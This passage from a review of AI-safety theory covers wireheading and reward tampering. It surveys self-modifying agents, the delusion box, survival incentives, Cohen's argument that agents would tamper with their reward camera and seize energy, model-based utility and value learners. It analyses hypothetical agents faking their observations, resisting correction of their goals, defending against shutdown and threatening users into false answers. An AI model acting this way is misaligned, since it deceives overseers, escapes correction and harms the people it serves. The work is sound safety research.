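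Hibbard assumed that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The formula also assumes that the same u scores every future, including futures in which the agent has adopted another policy. An agent that evaluates by the later reading does not satisfy this formula, so the proof does not apply to it.

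Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made the choice of scoring function explicit. At every step t, their agent takes an action in the world and can also choose its utility function for the next step. All the available functions return numbers between 0 and 1. They compared three kinds of agent, which value an action taken at step t as follows, with the sums running over all steps k from t onwards:

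| Agent | Value of an action at step t | Who chooses later actions in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | the present policy |
| Ignorant | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) | the present policy |
| Realistic | expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) | the policy in place by then |

The hedonistic agent resembles Heinisch's Agent 2, except that its new utility function also scores the step at which the agent installs it. The ignorant agent makes the same forecasting error as Agent 1, and the realistic agent works like Agent 4.

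For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to install a utility function that always returns 1. Since no function can return more than 1, no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and this plan reaches that value after any history. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, while an agent that kept its function and received 0.6 per step would get 6. Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policies, so the cause is the agent's scoring rule, and better foresight would not help. They suggest that after such a change the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores, or might not care whether anyone shut it down, but they leave open which to expect.

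An ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions no matter how it modifies itself, so it is indifferent between harmless and disastrous modifications. It has no incentive to wirehead, but it might damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent is the safe one because, if its first policy is optimal by its realistic value, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its *original* utility function. The proof works one step at a time. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so installing a successor that would choose badly after any of them would lower expected utility, and an optimal agent would not do it. The result covers only situations that the agent's actual choices can lead to, so a successor may still have bad instructions for situations that will never arise.

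Everitt and colleagues improve on Hibbard's result by showing that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless when judged by the agent's original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. They point out that Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. A realistic agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, if the change doesn't make its choices worse.

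In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would make the replacement, but a realistic agent would not, because it would predict that its later self would no longer care which moves it made and would win fewer games.

### How far the result reaches

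The theorem assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each will do. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves. The realistic agent's function therefore cannot penalise a modification for its own sake, so the agent doesn't refuse the command out of a dislike of self-modification. Omohundro's exceptions are compatible with the theorem because this second assumption excludes them. In his deterrence case, the thief's behaviour depends on which function the agent has installed, and in another case, the utility function is about its own stored value.

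Real agents also make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops the assumption that the agent optimises perfectly and finds that self-modification can then make its alignment deteriorate exponentially. Inaccurate knowledge alone does not have this effect in that model. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a realistic agent has a reason to avoid a successor with a different function only to the extent that the successor would act differently and so score lower by the current function. This discourages changes of function but does not rule them out, and the paper's simulations include cases where the agent fails to preserve its function.

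Where the theorem does apply, the result may not be what the maker wants. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's original function, and they admit that realistic agents do well by that measure almost by definition. If the maker wrote the function badly, the agent will resist having it corrected. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions to learn can lower its expected utility. A later section covers a similar problem with functions that an agent is supposed to learn from evidence.

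The theorem shows that a realistic agent will not replace its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out the chess agent modifying the chess program to send high rewards when it is not winning. The chess agent's utility function is the reward it receives through the interface, so an agent still using that function would score false rewards as highly as real ones.

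## Agents that value their own observations: the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined whether agents that receive no rewards have a problem similar to the chess agent's problem with false rewards. They gave four kinds of agent a way to rewrite their observations before receiving them, and concluded that three of the four would use it.

### How the agents choose

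All four are variants of AIXI and share one rule for choosing actions. Write h for the history so far, ha for that history followed by action a, and hao for the same history followed by observation o. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

v(h) = w × u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first equation defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation. The second defines the value of a history as the utility u at its latest step, multiplied by a weight w for how much that step counts, plus the value of the best next action.

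The agent assigns probabilities by treating the environment as an unknown computer program. It starts with a prior probability for every possible program and discards the ones whose output conflicts with its observations. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight. Only an agent with AIXI's unlimited computing power is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so if such an agent does something its maker did not intend, poor planning is not the cause.

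These agents score every future with the same u, so they already evaluate by their current utility function. This makes them a good test of whether doing so is enough.

### The box

Ring and Orseau divided the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. The box applies a function d that turns observations into observations:

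oₜ = d(oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is what the inner environment sends at step t, and oₜ is what the agent receives. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, the program d that it writes for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, d returns every observation unchanged.

In the factory, the box could be a program in the cable between the camera and the agent. The agent could set the program to report 9,999 clips whatever the camera records. Putting a picture in front of the camera is a cruder way to do the same thing.

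The agents differ only in their utility functions and in which future steps they count:

| Agent | Utility after history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (reinforcement-learning) | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with each step counting half as much as the one before |
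| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

In the last row, ρ(h) is the combined prior probability of the programs the agent has not yet ruled out. The agent's utility rises as it rules out more programs.

### When the reward agent uses the box

The reward agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Only doubt about whether the box exists might stop it from doing so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box.

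If the agent tries to use the box, its average reward is more than P × 1, even if we count nothing for the case in which there is no box. If it doesn't try, its average reward is less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent must therefore prefer the box once

P > P × r + 1 − P

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time P passes 0.67. At an average of 0.9, the figure is 0.91.

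These are upper limits on how sure the agent has to be, and it may switch much earlier. If it expects r from honest work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from a failed attempt, it will switch when P exceeds r, which is 0.5 or 0.9 in the two examples. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce its reward, any positive probability is enough. So a high reward for honest work delays the switch only if a failed attempt would reduce the agent's reward.

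Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. The bound doesn't show that an agent will ever become so confident. Ring and Orseau also note that the Gödel machine would be no safeguard. This design by Jürgen Schmidhuber rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, and using the box is an improvement according to the reward agent's utility function.

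### A goal made of observations

For the goal-seeking agent, what matters is how much time the box saves. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would meet the goal takes s steps, while getting there by real work takes l steps. Because each step of delay halves the value of success, using the box is worth more than P × 2⁻ˢ, and working is worth less than 2⁻ˡ. The agent will use the box no later than when

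P > 2ˢ⁻ˡ

If real work takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the limit is 1/128, so a belief of less than one per cent is enough. If real work takes four steps instead of ten, the limit is 1/2. If the box saves no time, the limit is 1 and the agent has no reason, on this argument, to use the box.

"Goal-seeking" is a misleadingly broad name for this agent, because its utility depends only on its observations. Its goal could be for the camera to show 1,000 clips, but not for 1,000 clips to exist. The result therefore doesn't apply to the agent in the earlier sections, whose utility depends on the clips themselves.

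### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent can have the box send it something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. It will become convinced that there is a box long before it understands the rest of its environment. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the environments with a box have a combined prior probability of 1/16, about four errors are enough to convince the agent that there is one. If the true environment alone has a prior of about one in a million, finding it takes about twenty. The agent has no reason to make the other sixteen errors when it can use the box to replace its real observations.

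The knowledge-seeking agent instead prefers a low ρ(h). If it tells the box to output zeros, it will see zeros in every environment that contains a box, so the zeros can't help it tell those environments apart. In the same example, ρ(h) could then not fall below 1/16, while looking at the inner environment could bring it down towards one in a million. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument concerns a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

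This agent's utility is also a function of its history of actions and observations, so not every such function makes an agent fool itself. The history includes the program the agent sent to the box, and observations that the agent could have predicted from that program add nothing to −ρ(h).

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Its good behaviour with the delusion box seems weak support for that conclusion, because an agent can be immune to delusion and still not want what its maker wants. A knowledge-seeking agent would not fool itself about the factory, but it has no interest in paperclips and might take the machines apart to learn from the result.

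### Does Dewey's alternative escape?

In *Learning what to value* (2011), Daniel Dewey contrasted reward maximisers with what he called observation-utility maximisers. A reward maximiser has an incentive to manipulate the source of its rewards. If a supervisor typed in the factory agent's score each evening, the agent might deceive the supervisor or take over the keyboard. The designer of an observation-utility maximiser gives it a utility function over histories of interaction, which the agent uses to rank possible histories itself instead of receiving a score.

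A reward, in Dewey's sense, reaches the agent from the environment along with its other observations, and something can alter it on the way. A utility function's output doesn't reach the agent through a keyboard or wire, so the agent gains nothing from corrupting a supervisor. This difference is more than bookkeeping, even though we could define a "reward" at the final step as whatever the utility function returns.

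An agent that values its own observations may still gain from corrupting its camera. If its utility function gives one point for each clip visible in the camera's feed, the agent avoids the problem with the supervisor but will still use the delusion box.

The designer could use the record of actions to block this, for example by giving no points for anything observed while the box is altering the feed. But the agent could still hold up a picture, which involves no program in the cable. To cover every such trick, the function would have to estimate the number of clips in the tray from everything the agent had done and seen. That is close to Hibbard's remedy, which the next section covers. Dewey instead proposed an agent that learns its utility function from evidence.

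### What a deluded agent does next

The delusion box has to alter only the part of each observation that contains the reward. It can leave the rest unchanged, so the reward agent can still observe the world while using the box. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike the drug user, loses none of its capacity to reason or take in information.

To see what it would do with that capacity, they moved the agent's code into the inner environment, where other things could read and change it. They also defined a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They argued that a reward agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as the survival agent. The reward agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, and it gets 0 when it loses its code, so the two utility functions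 always return the same number.

The exact match depends on several assumptions:

- The code can only be the original or that of the simpleton from the Simpleton Gambit, which here also sets the box to output 0.
- The information about the true reward also reaches the agent in the part of the observation that it leaves alone, so the delusion hides nothing from it.
- The agent already knows how its environment works.

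Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour from learning agents and in less artificial cases. The reason, which is fairly general, is that an agent already getting the maximum at every step can get more only by having more steps.

The range of possible rewards can also affect whether a deluded agent protects itself. In many models, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which plan is best. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a model in which it does, because death has the same value as receiving 0 from then on. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, a deluded agent would give itself 0 at every step, which has the same value as death, so it would have no reason to protect itself.

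The choice is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents because they must replace their real observations, so they can't watch for danger while deluding themselves. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state and use the box there. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one. A prediction-seeking agent has to learn about the world to stay alive, but learning involves making the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

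Caring about survival can also make an agent timid. In one of the paper's examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

A stranger possibility is the "Utilitron", an agent that keeps enlarging its own maximum. An agent that wants the largest possible number in the factory's register would write 9,999 and then start adding digits. In the extreme case, it would turn the universe into storage for one number. This can't happen to Ring and Orseau's reward agent, since its utility function stops at 1. It could happen if the maker wrote the function as "the larger the number, the better" and the four digits were only a limit of the hardware. No number, including the 9,999 of a full register, would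 satisfy such an agent even briefly.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Ring and Orseau start with an agent that has already found the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would look for one, because it can't determine from its rewards whether its goal is the reward itself or something in the world that the reward represents.

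The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the magic box is a deliberate way to set aside the difficulty of measuring how good the world is. The problem arises even when the measurement is perfect.

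The number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees, so the agent can't tell which of the two its reward equals. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which rules out the number on the box. From then on, the agent tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy could always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will interfere, so the agent would compete with humans for all the energy on Earth.

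The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one by one:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a large bias against the hypothesis about the camera.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
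5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to the camera, and the last two make it dangerous. Cohen accepts that the third would probably fail for an agent that had only seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth with a memory cell that records wins. He thinks agents doing useful work in the physical world would have to model it anyway, so the hypothesis about the camera would not be much more complicated for them.

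He also assigns probabilities to his doubts. For instance, he gives a 25 per cent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of the relevant agents. He adds up the probabilities of every route to survival as if no two could occur together, and still gets at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe, given that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. He says he biased the estimates towards optimism, but they are one person's judgements, many of them about laws and politics.

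Critics have questioned whether an advanced reinforcement learner would try to get reward at all. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early what produces the score and then do more of it. He argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would consider it in other settings and find that it worked there too.

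A commenter on *AI X-risk >35%* replied with the example of a monk who predicts that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may still decline them because he knows they would turn him away from what he cares about now, such as seeing other people smile. As with Gandhi's pill, he judges the change by his current values. The example shows that an agent can understand the camera hypothesis without acting on it, but it doesn't apply to an agent that plans for reward. A later section discusses the evidence on whether training produces such agents.

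Cohen himself found a gap in the argument, which assumes that the agent can run the test. Suppose the agent stops receiving rewards, knows this, and tries to maximise what it would have received. The two hypotheses will never again predict different observations, so it can't rule out either. It is then rational to maximise a weighted average of the reward under each. A capable agent might put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also using vast resources to raise the number on the magic box. That would be wasteful, but much better for people than if the agent cared only about the camera.

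Other designs reduce an agent's incentive to tamper or its ability to do so. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards gives up a large share of them if it stops to experiment. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, combined short-term planning with physical containment. Their design seals the agent in with a human operator until the current episode ends. Under a formal assumption that they tested empirically, the agent eventually learns that changing the outside world won't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to do it.

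### Would a wireheaded agent be inert?

These arguments conflict with the common picture of a wireheaded machine that sits idle. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward maximiser may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. That is a fair criticism of the original AIXI, which calculates as if it were outside the world, but it doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's later agents, whose code is part of the environment and appears in their own observations.

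Whether the agent tries to protect itself also depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gets 1 for every step it survives and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being switched off at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it expects a total of about 632. With defences that cut the risk to 0.01 per cent, it would expect about 952, so it would try to build them even if there were nearly a one in three chance that people would catch it and switch it off at once. For an agent that counts only the next ten steps, the defences would raise the expected total from 9.945 to 9.995, so it would not try to build them if the chance of getting caught were above about 0.5 per cent.

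A wireheaded agent may well stay idle if it plans only a few steps ahead, doesn't understand that anyone can switch it off, or would be at greater risk if it were noticed than if it did nothing. The last two conditions may be temporary, because a reward agent that alters only its reward still receives accurate information about everything else and can keep learning about the people who could switch it off.

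## Utility defined over a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents used the delusion box because their utility depended on what they observed. Hibbard proposed making utility depend instead on what the agent believes causes its observations. An agent with a *model-based utility function* infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, then computes utility from the states of that model.

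Hibbard illustrated the idea with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He couldn't hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Their happiness mattered to him, and he assessed it from a mental model. He could also watch a film without being deluded, because what he saw on the screen updated his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

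### From a history to a utility

In Hibbard's scheme, a model is a program q that takes the agent's actions and produces observations, usually with some randomness. It also keeps track of internal states that the agent can't observe. Given a history h, the agent adopts the most probable program:

λ(h) = the q with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, given the actions in h. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The prior ρ(q) is higher for shorter programs.

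Call the winning program q₀. Several histories z of its internal states may be consistent with h, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z)

In the factory, u₀ would return the number of clips in the tray according to z. The agent then chooses actions by expected utility, as before.

Suppose the factory agent has been running for months. It has seen the count rise when the machines ran, drop to zero when a box blocked the lens, and return to its old value when someone removed the box. Something must have stored the old value in the meantime, so the best model has a variable for the contents of the tray that is separate from the camera's count. The agent has also learned how cameras respond to pictures.

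When the agent considers Screen, its present model predicts ten clips in the tray and a count of 5,000. The utility function uses the first number, so Screen scores 10 and Build scores 1,000. Even if the agent thought the picture might somehow produce 5,000 real clips, it would have to give that a probability of almost one in five before Screen scored higher than Build.

The calculation needs the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent can discount a count of 5,000 only if it remembers putting up the picture. Hibbard's result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's because their self-deluding agents computed utility from observations alone.

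### Two agents that leave the box alone

Hibbard tested the idea on two small environments with a delusion box. In the simpler one, a variable s is set at random to true or false every four steps. The agent normally sees s, but it can use the box to choose what it sees instead. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches s.

An agent that watches s guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An agent that got 1 for matching its *observation* would keep the box on, because it could set the box to display its own guess and score 1 at every step.

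In the other environment, utility depends on a variable the agent never sees and has to infer from two others that it does see. All three variables follow a fixed pattern, except that each step has a one per cent chance of a disruption. The agent has to keep watching for disruptions, and using the box would make its estimates less accurate.

In both environments, the agent refuses the box because it needs information. The agent would reject Screen even if it never needed the camera again, for the more basic reason that a picture doesn't make any clips. This difference matters in a deterministic world, where, as Hibbard acknowledges, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking and has no reason to keep its view clear, but it would still gain nothing by faking the count.

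Hibbard describes these as examples and does not claim to have proved that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard still maintains that model-based utility functions can avoid it.

### The addict and the hair dryer

In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, using his model of the world, that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, which would be bad for things he cares about now.

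The example shows that an agent can model its own future motives as well as the contents of a tray. As with Gandhi's pill, its refusal depends both on what the model predicts and on evaluating that prediction by its current utility function.

In his other example, a pistol is lying on the table and he models it as a hair dryer, so he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. The fault is in his model rather than his goal, and he isn't deluding himself to feel better. Hibbard accepts that model-based utility requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. *Math for AI safety* (2026) has a milder example, a pizza delivery drone with a mislabelled map. The drone chooses among the futures its model predicts, but the world may not behave as the model does.

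This doesn't fully resolve the worry about accuracy. A pistol that looks like a hair dryer will cause trouble whatever the agent wants, so people are likely to discover the error. But an agent could have an excellent model of wire, machines and customers and be wrong only about pictures. It would run the factory well until a picture became available, and then choose Screen, believing it was making paperclips.

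### Counting gliders

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than Hibbard. He argued that designers have no practical way to specify a powerful AI that really pursues a goal in the outside world unless they explicitly write its utility function over a model of that world.

His example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In the example, an AI lives inside a universe like this, and its makers want it to maximise the number of gliders. Only a small part of the grid, the AI's "screen", directly affects its senses.

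Yudkowsky's challenge is to find a quantity that depends only on the cells touching the screen, that the AI can maximise, and that corresponds to the number of gliders everywhere else. For example, the number of gliders hitting the screen wouldn't work because the AI could build one source of gliders next to the screen and ignore the rest of the grid. He doubted there was any solution except to use the screen only for updating a model of the grid and have the utility function count gliders in the model. Even then, he thought the extra step might allow wireheading if the designers made any of several plausible minor errors.

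Yudkowsky's argument is a challenge rather than a proof, and it concerns what people can design. One participant in the discussion asked what it could mean for an AI to "want" gliders if it had no model in which to count them. Another suggested it could mean a tendency to produce many gliders in many different environments. An AI with a tangled design might have that tendency even if nobody could find a model inside it. The argument doesn't rule out such an AI, but it suggests that nobody would know how to build one on purpose.

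### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, who took part in the same discussion, repeated an objection that a reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* had already raised. An agent computes its model of the world from sensory input and internal state, so a utility function applied to that model is still a function of input and state. The same is true of the AI that counts gliders. Tyler saw no problem in this, because every agent has to work this way.

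The mathematics supports him. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat Hibbard's proposal as a reward based on the agent's beliefs. They point out that beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise, so a function of the history can capture any task that a function of the beliefs can. In one of their examples, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area but can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A function of its history could prevent this by rewarding it only for the best way to deliver the diamond, which is to step up once, then move right and then stop. But a designer who knew enough to write that function could have programmed the moves directly.

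So Tyler is right about what a utility function is computed from, which is different from what it is about. An astronomer computes a star's age from light that reaches a telescope, but the result is about the star. Shining a torch into the telescope would change the input to the calculation but not the star's age.

Two functions can likewise take the same history as input but be about different things. One returns the camera's latest count, and the other returns the model's estimate of the number of clips in the tray. Even if we say that both have the same domain because both take histories as input, the agent's choice still depends on which feature of the history its function ranks. The disagreement with Tyler is then mostly about the word "domain".

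### When the agent chooses its evidence

The astronomer wants to know how old the star is. An agent that wanted a high estimate would have a reason to point the telescope wherever it expected favourable evidence. This is a harder test of the distinction, because the agent can raise the estimate without faking anything.

Suppose the factory receives a sealed crate. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to a model of the supplier in which the crate contains 1,000 clips, and 0.6 to a model in which the crate is empty. The agent can order an accurate test or a lenient one. The lenient test always reports a full crate as full, but reports an empty crate as full 60 per cent of the time.

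The lenient test will report "full" with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76. After that report, the probability that the crate really is full will be 0.4/0.76, or about 0.53. The model with the full crate will then be the more probable of the two. The agent's preference between the tests depends on which beliefs it uses to score the result:

| Beliefs used to count the clips | Accurate test | Lenient test |
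|---|---|---|
| The single most probable model after the test | 400 | 760 |
| Both models after the test, weighted by probability | 400 | 400 |
| Both models now, weighted by probability | 400 | 400 |

An agent that scores the future using its most probable later model will prefer the worse test. Its utility function counts clips, and the agent doesn't touch the camera or the register, but it is in effect seeking favourable evidence. The distinction between what a utility function is computed from and what it is about doesn't prevent this.

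Weighting both later models by probability removes the advantage, but only if the agent remembers which test it ordered. If it made itself forget that the test was lenient, it would take every "full" result at face value, and its expected later estimate would be 760 again. An agent that uses its present beliefs gains nothing from choosing the lenient test or forgetting that it did, because neither adds clips to a crate.

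Hibbard's 2012 formulas leave some room for the mistake because they derive the model from the same history they score, although his worked examples fix the model after training. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* removes the ambiguity by having the agent infer q₀ from its history so far and use that model to score every possible continuation. The reply to Tyler holds for this agent.

The agent must still keep learning, however, and a new model may express the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the function that reads these numbers stays the same, replacing the first model with the second will reverse the agent's behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, or to ensure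 that the function changes to match any new model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such incentive if it assumes that its later actions will follow its present model, but this assumption is false whenever the model is going to change.

### When the model has the wrong variables

A designer can't write a utility function in terms of the model's variables before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard therefore has the designer supply specifications, such as a verbal description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to structures in its model. To make utility depend on John Smith's health, the designer would have to supply enough for the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. The match may also change as the agent learns more. Hibbard thinks designers will know enough about the physical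 world to write specifications that work in it.

A specification that matches the wrong thing could do more harm than one that matches nothing. During the factory agent's training, the number of clips in the tray always equalled the number of clip-shaped things in front of the lens, so a specification made of camera images would fit either count. If the agent picks the second, Screen scores 5,000, even though the model is accurate and the agent is scoring the future with its present beliefs. Everitt and colleagues raise a related problem. If an agent learns its model only by predicting observations, nothing in that training makes the model represent progress on the task unless some possible observation would reveal it.

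Even a correct match may not last if the agent changes its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined. Its new model may not include atoms at all, and the agent can't make plans until it works out what its old goal means in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

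Agents that value only their observations don't have this problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc acknowledged this advantage but found the approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposed translating the new model into the old one. The translation gives each new state probabilities over the old states, and its utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A program searches for a translation that lets each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about observations and the effects of actions.

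De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The new right-hand end got a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

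He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The example is also easy, because the agent can see when it has reached the place it wants to be. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent could not find out by exploring the corridor whether the middle position was really about half as good as its goal, because it would already know where all five positions are.

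## When the utility function has to be learned

The maker of a paperclip factory can at least try to specify what a paperclip is, but nobody knows how to write down a utility function for a task such as making people happy, so the agent would have to learn it from people. A *value learner* is an agent that is uncertain which of several utility functions is right and updates on evidence, such as answers to its questions. But an agent that can influence the evidence may steer it towards whichever function is easiest to satisfy.

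### Why a learner has to look ahead

Dewey proposed a value learner that scores an action as follows:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The first sum runs over the histories h that might follow action a, and the second over the candidate functions U. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything the agent will have done and seen by the end of h. The agent therefore scores each history using the beliefs about its goal that it would hold at the end of it.

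*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's proposal, explains the reason with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which at a small loss of utility. If it scored every future by its present equal mixture of the two possible goals, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever it had found out, so it would have no reason to find out. Under Dewey's formula, a delivery to the place where it has learned the customer is would be worth 1. If finding out lowers utility by 0.1, the drone expects 0.9 if it finds out first and 0.5 if it guesses.

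This seems to conflict with the argument for judging the future by the current utility function. The hedonistic agent wireheads because it takes its later utility function into account, but the drone works properly only because it takes its later beliefs into account.

### Asking and forcing

A simple case shows how to reconcile the two. A user wants either tea or coffee, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. Bringing tea is worth 1 if the user wants tea, bringing coffee is worth 3 if the user wants coffee, and bringing the wrong drink is worth 0. The agent can ask the user and bring the drink they name, bring coffee without asking, or threaten the user into saying "coffee", which does not change what they want.

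| How the agent scores the result | Ask | Bring coffee without asking | Force the answer "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed half-and-half mixture of the two functions | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The belief the answer produces, taken at face value | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Present beliefs about the wish and how the answer depends on it | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that uses the fixed mixture makes the same mistake as the drone. It values coffee at 0.5 × 3 and tea at 0.5 × 1 even after an honest answer, so asking only creates a risk that it will bring tea. An agent that takes the answer at face value wants to ask, but it prefers forcing because it expects to end up certain that the user wants coffee.

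In the last row, the agent uses its present beliefs but still updates them on evidence. It knows that an honest user will say "coffee" only if they want coffee, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2. It also knows that a threatened user will say "coffee" either way, so a forced answer leaves the probability that they want coffee at 0.5, and the plan is worth 1.5. An agent can judge the future by its present beliefs and still learn if those beliefs cover how the evidence comes about.

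Dewey's formula can produce either of the last two rows, depending on P(U | h). The agent will ask if the designer treats a threat followed by "coffee" as no evidence about the right function, but it will threaten if the designer defines that function as whatever the user says. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to pick out the nines from handwritten digits.

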